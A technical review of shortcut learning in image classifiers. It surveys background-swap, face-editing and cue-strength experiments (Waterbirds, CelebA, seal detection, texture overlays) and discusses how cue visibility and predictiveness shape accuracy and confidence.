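For Waterbirds, removing the cue means placing the same bird on the opposite type of background. When the network correctly classifies a waterbird on a lake, moving the bird to a land background both removes evidence for "waterbird" and adds evidence against it, so the measured effect combines the two changes.

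Wang and Lu ran both images through a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), both trained on the dataset. At one layer, they took the internal values at the background's positions in the original image and replaced them with those from the swapped image. They left the values at the bird's positions alone and let the network finish its calculation. They repeated this separately for each layer, and measured how much of the cue's effect the replacement undid:

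share undone = [z(c), original − z(c), after replacement] / effect

If the logit is 6 on the lake and 2 in the forest, the effect is 4. A replacement that lowers the lake logit to 2.4 undoes 90% of the effect, and one that lowers it to 5.6 undoes 10%.

Replacement in the early layers undid most of the effect, but replacement in later layers undid little of it. Wang and Lu call the point of change lock-in, and they recorded it where replacement undid no more than 20% of the effect for three layers in a row. On Waterbirds, they found lock-in in 90.8% of the pairs for the ResNet-50 and 93.1% for the transformer, typically starting about 60% of the way through the network. On UrbanCars, where they also removed objects that had appeared beside the cars, they found it in 86.2% and 89.4% of the pairs, respectively.

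The likely explanation is that the network mixes information from different parts of the picture as it processes it. In the later layers of a ResNet, a position on the bird also contains information about the lake around it. The transformer bases its answer on a separate summary vector, which has already gathered information from the background and which the procedure never replaces. When Wang and Lu replaced a wider area, lock-in came later but remained common. Even the widest replacement left at least a tenth of the positions unchanged.

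As a control, they replaced the values with those from another background of the same type, which they call a sham edit. This did not reproduce the pattern, and neither did replacing values at random positions. The timing depended only moderately on the choice of new background. For 2,312 images, they repeated the test with backgrounds chosen without regard to the bird, and the lock-in depths from the two versions had a rank correlation of 0.79.

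In the experiment, the network had already processed the lake before the researchers replaced its traces. The paper's subtitle, which says that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed", refers to this removal inside the network, not to removing the lake from the picture. A correction method that erases the background's positions late in the network will therefore leave much of the background's influence in place.

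Wang and Lu built a correction that chooses a layer before lock-in for each image. Averaged over the two networks, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 75.8% to 93.8%, compared with 91.4% for the best single layer. It also reduced the distance between the class probabilities and those for the swapped image to 14% of the original, on average. The method needs an outline of the background in every image it corrects, which a user would not normally have.

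### Editing faces

Researchers can move a bird to a new background because the bird and background occupy separate parts of the picture. In the CelebA task, the label depends on hair colour and the cue is gender, which shows in the jaw, brow, skin, facial hair and hairline. Researchers cannot paste this cue onto another face, and no photographs exist of the same person with the other sex's features, so they edit the portrait with a generative model instead.

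*CounterFace* (2024), a collection of synthetic faces for testing face recognition, lists three requirements for such an edit. The result must still be a plausible picture of the same person, show the intended change, and keep every other attribute the same. The last requirement serves the same purpose as keeping the object's pixels fixed in a background swap, and it is the hardest to meet.

One approach lets the classifier guide the edit. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, start with a network that compresses a picture into a list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. They adjust those numbers in the direction that most lowers a classifier's output, until the output has fallen by 0.6 or begins to rise again. They then show the original and edited pictures to a second classifier and calculate

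relative change = change in second classifier's output / change in first classifier's output

A value near 1 means that both outputs fell together, 0 means that the second did not change, and −1 means that it rose as much as the first fell. This reverses the usual swap, in which the experimenter chooses a cue in advance. Here, the experimenter finds out which other attributes change when the classifier's output falls.

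Cohen and colleagues tested the method by deliberately biasing a smile classifier, adding 0.3 times the output of an arched-eyebrows classifier to its output. For one portrait, the relative change of the eyebrows classifier rose from 0.01 to 0.97, and the edited picture showed different eyebrows. The method can evidently detect a strong bias when the generator can draw the feature involved.

For real classifiers, the results varied in size:

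| Classifier and training | Second classifier | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, standard | water background | 0.35 |
| Waterbird, standard | land background | −0.36 |
| Waterbird, group DRO | water background | 0.25 |
| Waterbird, group DRO | land background | −0.22 |
| Blond hair, standard | male | −0.052 |
| Blond hair, group DRO | male | 0.025 |

When an edit lowered the standard waterbird classifier's output by 0.6, the water classifier's output typically fell by about 0.21. When an edit lowered the blond-hair classifier's output by 0.6, the "male" output rose by only about 0.03.

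The small figure for blond hair is surprising, given how badly standard networks do on blond men, but it doesn't show that gender hardly matters to them. The edit makes whatever change lowers the output fastest, and darkening the hair is probably enough. Also, when a classifier is nearly certain of a person's gender, its probability is close to 0 or 1 and barely moves even if its logit changes a good deal.

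A large relative change can also mislead in the other direction. Cohen and colleagues point out that two classifiers may respond together only because they share a shortcut. If "cow" and "chicken" classifiers both lower their outputs when an image contains a beach, an edit that adds a beach will make them look related. In their tests on 40 facial attributes, the classifiers differed only in their last layer, so they all used the same internal features. The classifiers for pointy noses and smiles, for example, moved together much more than expected from the labels in the training data. This could be due to a real shortcut or a side effect of the shared features.

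Conversely, "male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated in the labels, but edits aimed at one had little effect on the other. A classifier therefore doesn't necessarily use a correlation in its training data, which is a reason to test for shortcuts with edits instead of inferring them from label counts.

*Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier method that chooses the cue first. It uses a face generator to add or remove attributes such as a beard or heavy makeup, and records the average change in a smile classifier's output. This average keeps the sign of each change, so it shows whether a beard makes "smiling" more or less likely on average. But it could be zero if a beard raises the output for half of the faces and lowers it for the rest. The average size of the change, which Sahoo and colleagues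 used for birds, would detect those changes but doesn't show their direction. An experiment can avoid both problems by reporting both averages.

### Edits that change several attributes

A generator tends to change attributes together if they often appear together in its training photographs. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a generator that removed makeup when asked to make a face more male, but kept long hair because CelebA contains men with long hair. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025), edits towards "male" removed makeup, lipstick and wavy hair. An edit to make a woman look older gave her whiter hair and less makeup. If a classifier's confidence changes after such an edit, we can't tell which change to the image caused it.

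Denton and colleagues tried to limit the problem when they built their edits. To find the direction for an attribute, they trained a linear classifier to separate the codes of faces with and without it. They balanced both sets for gender and for smiling, so that the edit would not accidentally add a smile. They chose not to edit gender itself, arguing that the edit would change a bundle of correlated features that people read as signs of gender, and that presenting these as a single attribute would reinforce stereotypes.

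Another safeguard is to test what an edit suggests on a real face. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) found that editing a frown into a picture could change a classifier's answer from "young" to "old". The researchers then frowned in real life and also changed the classifier's answer. Their edits also suggested that a smile classifier relied on high cheekbones and red cheeks, and they found that putting red makeup on the cheeks increased its confidence. Such checks cover only a few faces, but they rule out the generator as the cause.

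In the most careful test of the CelebA shortcut, people screened the edited images. For *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to change the sex-related features of 720 portraits, chosen to balance sex and blond hair. Five annotators judged each pair of original and edited portraits against a list of features such as jawline, facial hair and hairline, and the researchers kept only 230 pairs. Even then, they had to make an exception for makeup because the model so often removed it from women's faces. Five new annotators found that 96.5% of the remaining edits changed the person's apparent sex correctly, and that hair colour and smiling stayed the same in about 96%.

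A network with standard training changed its answer about blond hair in 10.26% of these pairs. On the original test photographs, its rate of giving a particular answer differed much more, by up to 47.10 percentage points, between men and women with the same true hair label. Both figures are based on the network's answers, not its confidence in them.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first averages over all the pairs and the second comes from the label with the larger difference. If every changed answer involved a blond person, and blond people made up half of the pairs, the rate among them would be about 21%, which is still less than half of 47.

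Jung and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to traits that correlate with sex, such as hair length. The edits are meant to leave hair length unchanged, but it differs between the men and women in the original photographs. A network that links long hair with blond hair would therefore treat men and women differently in the original photographs but make the same prediction for both versions of an edited face.

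Their training experiments fit this explanation. When they trained a network to give the same answer for a face and its edited copy, the share of changed answers fell to 2.53%, but the difference between men and women rose slightly, to 51.01 points. A paired edit is better evidence about the features it changes, but it can miss much of a shortcut when the cue is a cluster of features and the edit changes only some of them.

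### A seal detector on new backgrounds

Some networks' outputs hardly change when the usual background is missing. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a detector that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. Its training photographs all included seals on floating ice, so it could have learned to rely on the ice. The researchers cut the seals out of 44 test images and pasted them onto 15 generated backgrounds, including a desert, a city and an office.

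Across the 660 resulting pictures, average confidence fell by only 0.031 from the original 0.696. The detector found nothing in 42 pictures (6.4%). These failures were concentrated in pictures with beaches (31.8% of beach pictures), rocky ground (18.2%) and winter landscapes (15.9%), where sand, rocks or snow sometimes obscured the seals.

Removing the seals had a far larger effect. When the researchers filled the gaps with realistic ice or water, the detector found nothing in 36 of the 44 images, and average confidence fell by 0.588. Its confidence therefore depended mostly on the animals, but it was less reliable at telling seals from other objects. In 20 images, the editing model replaced the seals with convincing boats, and the detector labelled half of those as seals.

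The average fall of 0.031 probably understates how much the new backgrounds mattered. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues compared the highest confidence anywhere in each picture, counting anything below 0.40 as zero. On some backgrounds, the detector mistook clouds or studio equipment for seals, and because only the highest confidence counted, a false detection could hide the loss of a real one. The changes also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.188. If the 42 pictures without detections had started at the average confidence of 0.696, they alone would account for a fall of 0.044, so confidence in the others would have had to rise slightly on average.

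The study has no same-type control, such as seals moved to different ice. This omission matters less than it did for the birds, because a control is mainly needed to avoid blaming the type of background for a large change that any new scene would cause. Still, rises and falls could be cancelling out, and a control would show whether moving seals to different ice also produces changes of this size.

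The detector may have learned so little from the ice because of its task. It has to mark where each seal is, and ice surrounds the seals but also fills the rest of the picture, so ice is little help in telling whether a particular patch contains a seal. A Waterbirds classifier gives one label for the whole picture, and the background helps to predict that label. Swapping the ice for an office or a desert also removed a familiar background without adding evidence for a wrong class, because the detector has no other class to choose, whereas a lake behind a landbird is evidence for the waterbird class.

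## Making the cue stronger or weaker by degrees

Swapping one background for another compares only two states of the cue, which can hide how confidence changes between them. Suppose an object adds 2 to the log-odds for class A, and a cue for class B grows from 0 to 4. The additive model predicts:

| Cue evidence | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | A | A | tie | B | B |
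| Confidence | 88.1% | 73.1% | 50% | 73.1% | 88.1% |

Confidence is the same at the two ends but falls and then recovers in between. An experimenter who tested only the ends might conclude that the cue affects the answer but not the confidence. The log-odds for A are easier to interpret than confidence because they fall steadily from 2 to −2.

A classifier's confidence in its errors may depend on the strength of the misleading cue alone or on the difference in strength between the cue and the object. Confidence would rise with cue strength in both cases, so to tell them apart, the experimenter must also make the object easier or harder to see.

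### Visibility and predictiveness

"Cue strength" can mean the cue's visibility or its predictiveness. Visibility is how strongly the cue is present in a given image, for example its size or contrast, and an experimenter can change it after training. Predictiveness is how reliably the cue went with the label in the training data. A faint watermark on every training picture of a horse, and on no other picture, has low visibility but perfect predictiveness.

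Predictiveness determines how much an ideal learner would trust the cue. Suppose there are K equally common classes, each with its own cue. The cue matches the label with probability p, and the mismatches are spread evenly over the other classes. The cue's evidence for its own class over any other class is then

b = ln[p(K − 1) / (1 − p)]

With ten classes, b is 0 when p is 10%, 1.10 at 25%, 2.20 at 50% and 3.30 at 75%, and it grows without limit as p approaches 100%. The formula does not include visibility, because making the cue larger does not help an ideal learner that can already identify it.

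Real networks respond to such differences. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) use the term "availability" for how easily a network can extract a feature, which depends partly on the feature's size in the image. They generated data from two hidden numbers, one for the object and one for the cue, and scaled each separately in the network's input. The object's number indicated the right label 90% of the time. When the cue's scale was large enough, networks with a nonlinear layer relied on the cue more than the object, even when the cue was less predictive. Linear networks showed little of this bias.

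The researchers also derived an approximate rule for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Such a network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product s × μ, where s is the feature's scale and μ measures how far apart the classes lie on it. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one right 60% of the time has 0.25. The less accurate feature therefore has more influence once its scale is just over five times the other's. The rule and the experiments concern which feature a network relies on, not how confident it is.

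### Larger and smaller features

In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Max and Stuart Wolff tested the effect of size with ten simple features: three shapes, three textures and four coloured circles. Images in each class always contained two of these features, such as a plus sign and stripes, or a blue circle and a blocky pattern. After training ResNet-18 networks, the researchers showed them a plus sign beside a blue circle and recorded which class the networks chose. The two features had been equally reliable in training, so neither was a spurious cue and neither answer was wrong.

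The networks followed a feature more often the more pixels it covered, whether it was a shape, a texture or a colour. When the researchers swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the order of preference reversed. The new sizes probably applied to the training images too, so the reversal may partly reflect what the networks learned, not just which feature was easiest to detect in the test images.

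A second experiment avoided this problem by changing only the test images. The researchers took the cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues, replaced the texture around each object with white, then shrank the object. They tested a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the published shape bias and the share of answers that matched either cue.

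| Test images | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 14% | 52% | 34% |
| White background | 66.3% | 44% | 22% | 34% |
| White background, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 50% | 7% | 43% |
| White background, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 38% | 5% | 57% |

The researchers expected shrinking to favour shape, because halving an object's width and height leaves half of its outline but only a quarter of its textured surface. The result of the first reduction fits this explanation. The second reduction barely changed the shape bias, but the network gave about a quarter fewer shape answers. By then the texture had little influence left, and shrinking the object further mainly made it harder to recognise.

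The researchers also faded the background in steps between white and the original texture. The network's preference for texture rose roughly linearly as more of the background became visible. In the additive model, confidence in each image is lowest where cue and object are equally strong, so it falls and then recovers in any image that switches from shape to texture. Because this point differs between images, averaging over many of them gives a smooth rise in texture answers, which does not imply a gradual change in confidence.

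Hermann and colleagues used pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class, and varied both the shapes' sizes and how reliable each colour was. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even when the square's colour was more reliable. Like Wolff and Wolff, they recorded only the model's decisions.

### Small objects on misleading backgrounds

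Fatima, Jung and Keuper (*Corner Cases*, 2025) varied how visible the object was. They cut rectangles containing the labelled objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled the holes, and pasted the objects onto the resulting backgrounds at three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner. The background came from the same photograph or from another class. In a separate set of images, the background came from one of ten classes, such as gondola and volleyball, that a network could often identify with the object removed.

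The table gives the accuracy of a ConvNeXt network for objects in the centre:

| Object's share of the picture | Own background | Another class's background | Strongly spurious background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 59.6% | 20.2% | 8.2% |
| 9/64 | 74.4% | 50.8% | 27.0% |
| 1/4 | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.4% |

The last column covers only nine dog breeds and a turtle, but the network's accuracy on these animals against their own backgrounds was similar to that in the first column (57.4%, 79.0% and 83.2%).

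A larger object also hides more of the background. However, the object's area grows fourfold between the first and last rows, while the visible background shrinks only from 94% to 75% of the picture, so the test mostly measures the effect of the object's size. Enlarging the object raised accuracy by 20 points on its own background and by 47 points on another class's. A wrong background reduced accuracy most when the object was small, as the additive model predicts.

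Fatima and colleagues conclude that object size affects accuracy far more than position does, which holds for most of their results. The main exception is ConvNeXt with large objects on strongly spurious backgrounds. Moving the object to the corner lowered its accuracy from 45.4% to 17.0%, almost as much as shrinking the object to the smallest size in the centre. For the other four networks, size mattered much more than position on these backgrounds. ResNet-50's accuracy, for example, fell from 35.6% to 28.6% when the large object moved to the corner, but to 6.4% when it shrank.

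The small pictures still contained enough information to recognise many of the objects. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 11.8% of the smallest central objects on another class's background. After further training on equal numbers of every combination of size, position and background, it correctly classified 54.6%. The original network evidently gave small objects too little weight, or had not learned to recognise them at that size.

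The study reports accuracy but not confidence.

### Photographs ranked by how much of the cue they contain

Ordinary photographs also vary in how visible a cue is. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) sorted ImageNet photographs by this visibility. Pictures with plenty of water are at the top of the otter ranking, and pictures of otters on land are at the bottom.

The ranking uses features from the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. People inspected the five most important features for each class and judged whether each one responded to the object or to something else. Of 5,000 pairs of class and feature, they marked 630 as spurious, in 357 classes. The score of an image x is

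spuriosity(x) = average of [r(i, x) − m(i)] / d(i)

Here r(i, x) is how strongly spurious feature i responds to the image, and m(i) and d(i) are the mean and standard deviation of that response within the class. The average covers all the spurious features of the class.

The researchers compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked test photographs in each class. All 89 networks were 10 to 30 points less accurate when the cue was largely absent. Classes with large gaps in one network tended to have large gaps in others (average correlation 0.69), which suggests that the gaps come largely from the shared training data.

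In most classes, these photographs test the loss of a helpful cue rather than the presence of a misleading one. But in 15.7% of the classes, accuracy was lower when the cue was more visible. For "car wheel", it was 54.2 points lower. The body of a car is a spurious cue for that class but defines several other classes, so the classifier is less likely to predict "car wheel" when the car is more visible. Many of these photographs show a whole car, so it is hard to call predicting one of those other classes a mistake.

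*SpurLens* (2025) ranks images with an object detector, instead of a classifier's internal features, to test multimodal language models. People agreed with the detector about whether the cue was present in 92.5% of the checked images from COCO and 89.4% of those from ImageNet. Such rankings cover natural differences in how visible the cue is, which pasted images miss. However, every photograph shows a different object, so the effect of the cue is mixed with that of the object. For example, an otter surrounded by water may also be smaller or partly submerged. The ImageNet study also measured accuracy but not confidence.

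### How reliably the cue went with the label

The clearest evidence on predictiveness comes from Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. In one experiment, they filled the strokes of handwritten digits with ten textures, one for each digit. They varied the share of training images in which the texture matched the digit from 10%, which is chance level, to 100%. They trained simple classifiers on features from ten fixed sources, including pretrained networks, untrained networks and the raw pixels, and tested them on digits with the wrong texture.

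The paper mainly reports accuracy and the share of texture answers, but a secondary score gives some information about confidence. That score is the sum of the error rate, the share of texture answers and the expected calibration error, so subtracting the first two leaves the calibration error. The gap between average confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the calibration error. Average confidence is therefore at most accuracy plus calibration error.

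| Texture matched digit in training | Accuracy on conflicts | Texture answers | Calibration error | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58.9% | 5.1% | 0.208 | at most 80% |
| 25% | 56.8% | 9.0% | 0.222 | at most 79% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 17.4% | 0.270 | at most 78% |
| 75% | 38.3% | 31.3% | 0.378 | at most 76% |
| 100% | 0.5% | 97.5% | 0.960 | about 96% |

The last figure is more exact than the others because the classifiers gave almost no right answers, so the calibration error nearly equals the average confidence. When the texture had been a perfect guide in training, the classifiers followed it on almost every conflicting image and were about 96% confident. Their average confidence was at least 19 points higher than after training with a 75% match. Confident errors therefore became much more common as the texture came closer to being a perfect guide.

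Confidence may also have dipped slightly before this rise. The additive model predicts a dip because a growing cue must cancel the evidence for the object before outweighing it. But the figures for the first four rows are only upper limits, so they can't confirm the dip.

The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the cue alone from the effect of the difference between cue and object, because changing the training data can alter both. In a second experiment, Park and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 photographs with texture overlays, then removed the overlays at test time. Classifiers trained with textures that predicted the class no better than chance were right 65.9% of the time, but those trained with perfectly predictive textures were right only 35.6% of the time. The second group used the texture more and had also learned less about the objects. Ming and colleagues varied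 how often birds matched their backgrounds, and avoided this ambiguity only by removing the bird.

Later training can quickly change how a network uses a cue. Park and colleagues trained two complete networks on the photographs whose textures predicted the class only at chance. These networks followed the texture in 6.8% of conflicts. After one more pass through images in which the texture was highly predictive, they followed it in 82.7%. Averaging the texture's predictiveness over all of training would hide this effect.

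### A perfect cue that is hard to learn

A cue can predict every training label and still have little influence. *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, placed black silhouettes of handwritten digits on CIFAR-10 photographs. Each digit had its own set of 1 to 64 photographs, so the background always identified the digit. Larger sets made the shortcut harder to learn because the network had more photographs to associate with each digit, but they did not make the background less predictive or less visible.

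For the test, Hidayat reassigned the sets so that every background pointed to the wrong digit. With very few backgrounds per digit, a small network (LeNet) followed the background almost every time. With four, it was right 37.5% of the time. With eight, it was right 71.3% of the time and followed the background 26.9% of the time, so fewer than 2% of its answers matched neither the background nor the digit. With 32 or more, it was right over 91% of the time, close to its accuracy of about 94% on digits without backgrounds.

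The point at which the network stopped following the background also depended on the loss function and possibly on network size. The results above come from training with squared error. With cross-entropy, the more usual choice for classifiers, accuracy at eight backgrounds was 33.1 points lower. Two larger networks trained with squared error were right only 13.0% and 26.6% of the time, possibly because they could memorise more backgrounds. The comparison with larger networks is less reliable because Hidayat excluded some runs in which they failed to learn the training task.

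An experimenter therefore can't calculate the evidence b from the training frequencies alone. The formula for an ideal learner puts no limit on b, however many backgrounds there are. The thesis averages the probabilities of several networks to study ensembles but reports only the resulting labels, so it doesn't show whether confidence in the background's class also fell as the shortcut became harder to learn.

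### Visibility and predictiveness together

Park and colleagues also repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with the overlay at four levels of visibility. The table gives accuracy on conflicting images, followed by the share of answers that matched the texture.

| Overlay strength | Texture matched label 10% of the time | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 70.4%, 3.3% | 62.1%, 18.9% | 28.2%, 60.3% |
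| 0.25 | 62.2%, 4.3% | 51.7%, 24.9% | 15.8%, 78.6% |
| 0.35 | 56.9%, 4.9% | 44.9%, 29.3% | 11.4%, 85.5% |
| 0.50 | 52.0%, 5.6% | 38.3%, 34.3% | 7.8%, 90.3% |

When the texture carried no information about the label, making it more visible drew very few answers to its class. If the errors in the 10% column were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the texture's class would receive between 3.3% and 5.3% of all answers, almost exactly the observed share. Accuracy in that column still fell by 18 points as the overlay became stronger, evidently because the overlay hid the photograph.

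The same loss must affect the other columns. A stronger overlay makes the cue more visible and the object less visible, so the rise in texture answers from 60.3% to 90.3% overstates the effect of the cue alone. Placing the cue beside the object would avoid this, provided that enlarging one does not cover the other.

Hermann and colleagues found a similar combination of effects on Waterbirds, again measuring accuracy rather than confidence. They kept the birds 99% predictive of the label and varied how predictive the backgrounds were. As the backgrounds became more predictive, accuracy for birds on mismatched backgrounds fell by more than it would for an ideal learner. Enlarging the birds, removing patches of background and removing the background's colour each raised it.

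### When all the evidence becomes stronger

A more visible cue might raise confidence just because the image contains more signal of any kind. In *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, Shekhar and Rahnev tested this kind of effect without a spurious cue. For each task, they trained 25 copies each of a four-layer network, a VGG-19 and a ResNet-50 to judge which way striped patterns were tilted.

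One task superimposed two sets of stripes at right angles, and the network had to give the tilt of the set with the higher contrast. For the four-layer network, the contrasts were 0.2 and 0.168 in the weakest condition and 0.6 and 0.575 in the strongest. The researchers chose these contrasts so that accuracy stayed near 70% while the evidence for both answers increased. In the other two tasks, they raised the contrast of the stripes together with the noise or the variation in tilt.

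Confidence, measured as the probability of the chosen answer, rose in all three tasks and all three types of network. It was often above 90%, far higher than the accuracy. Temperature scaling lowered the four-layer network's average confidence from 96.8% to 73.7%, but confidence still rose from weak to strong images.

Shekhar and Rahnev traced the effect to the output layer. In the stronger conditions, the average outputs for the two tilts were further apart, and the outputs for each tilt also varied more from image to image. Together, these changes can leave accuracy the same while raising confidence. Suppose the log-odds for the right answer follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The network is right 69% of the time, with an average confidence of about 80%. If the mean and standard deviation both double, accuracy is still 69%, but average confidence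 rises to about 88% because more images have log-odds far from zero.

If a higher-contrast lake makes a network more confident that a landbird is a waterbird, the cause may be the link between lakes and waterbirds, or higher contrast may spread out the network's outputs in general. Testing a background that was equally common with both kinds of bird in training can help separate these explanations. If raising its contrast also makes the network more confident in its errors, the link with waterbirds can't be the whole explanation.

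Each network had a single output, so its confidence in each image depended entirely on the balance between the two tilts. Average confidence rose because that balance became more extreme in individual images, so the rise does not show that the networks ignored the evidence against their answers. An experiment with misleading cues could produce the same rise in average confidence even if confidence in each image exactly follows the difference between cue and object.

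### A grid of cue and object visibility

A fuller test would use one trained network, so that predictiveness stays the same, and vary the visibility of cue and object independently. With Waterbirds, for example, an experimenter could combine each bird at five contrast levels with each background at five contrast levels, which gives 25 versions of every pair. Contrast is better to vary than size because a larger bird covers more of the background. The experimenter would record every logit and also test each bird on plain grey and each background without a bird, to estimate a and b at every level.

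The four patterns described earlier would look different on this grid. One way to compare them is by the amount of cue evidence needed to reach 73.1% confidence in the cue's class. The last row again uses an illustrative drop of half the log-odds of the weaker evidence.

| What confidence follows | Object evidence 1 | Object evidence 2 | Object evidence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
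| Object alone | never | never | never |
| Difference | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Difference, with a drop for conflict | 2.5 | 4 | 7 |

On a chart with cue evidence on the horizontal axis and object evidence on the vertical axis, lines of equal confidence would be vertical if confidence depends only on cue evidence, horizontal if it depends only on object evidence, and diagonal if it depends on the difference between the two. If confidence also drops when the cue and object conflict, the region of low confidence around the diagonal would widen as both kinds of evidence increase.

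Errors alone would not reliably separate the last two patterns. When the cue wins, this drop has the same effect as multiplying the object evidence by 1.5, so a small mistake in estimating a could produce the same result. Correct answers are a better check. Under the plain difference, raising the cue from 2 to 3 shifts the log-odds by 1 at any level of object evidence. With the drop, the same increase shifts them by 1 when the object evidence is 1 and the cue wins, but by 1.5 when the object evidence is 6 and the object wins.

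If a classifier showed the effect that Shekhar and Rahnev found, its log-odds would vary more from image to image as both contrasts rose, but its accuracy would stay the same. To detect this, the experimenter would need images of many different birds in each cell of the grid, and would need to report the spread of the log-odds as well as the average.

The closest published experiments seem to be those of Park and colleagues, who crossed the cue's visibility with its predictiveness, and Fatima and colleagues, who crossed object size with background type. Recording logits for Fatima and colleagues' images would already fill in part of the grid. The comparison would need the same objects on every background, and several levels of contrast for each background instead of broad background types.
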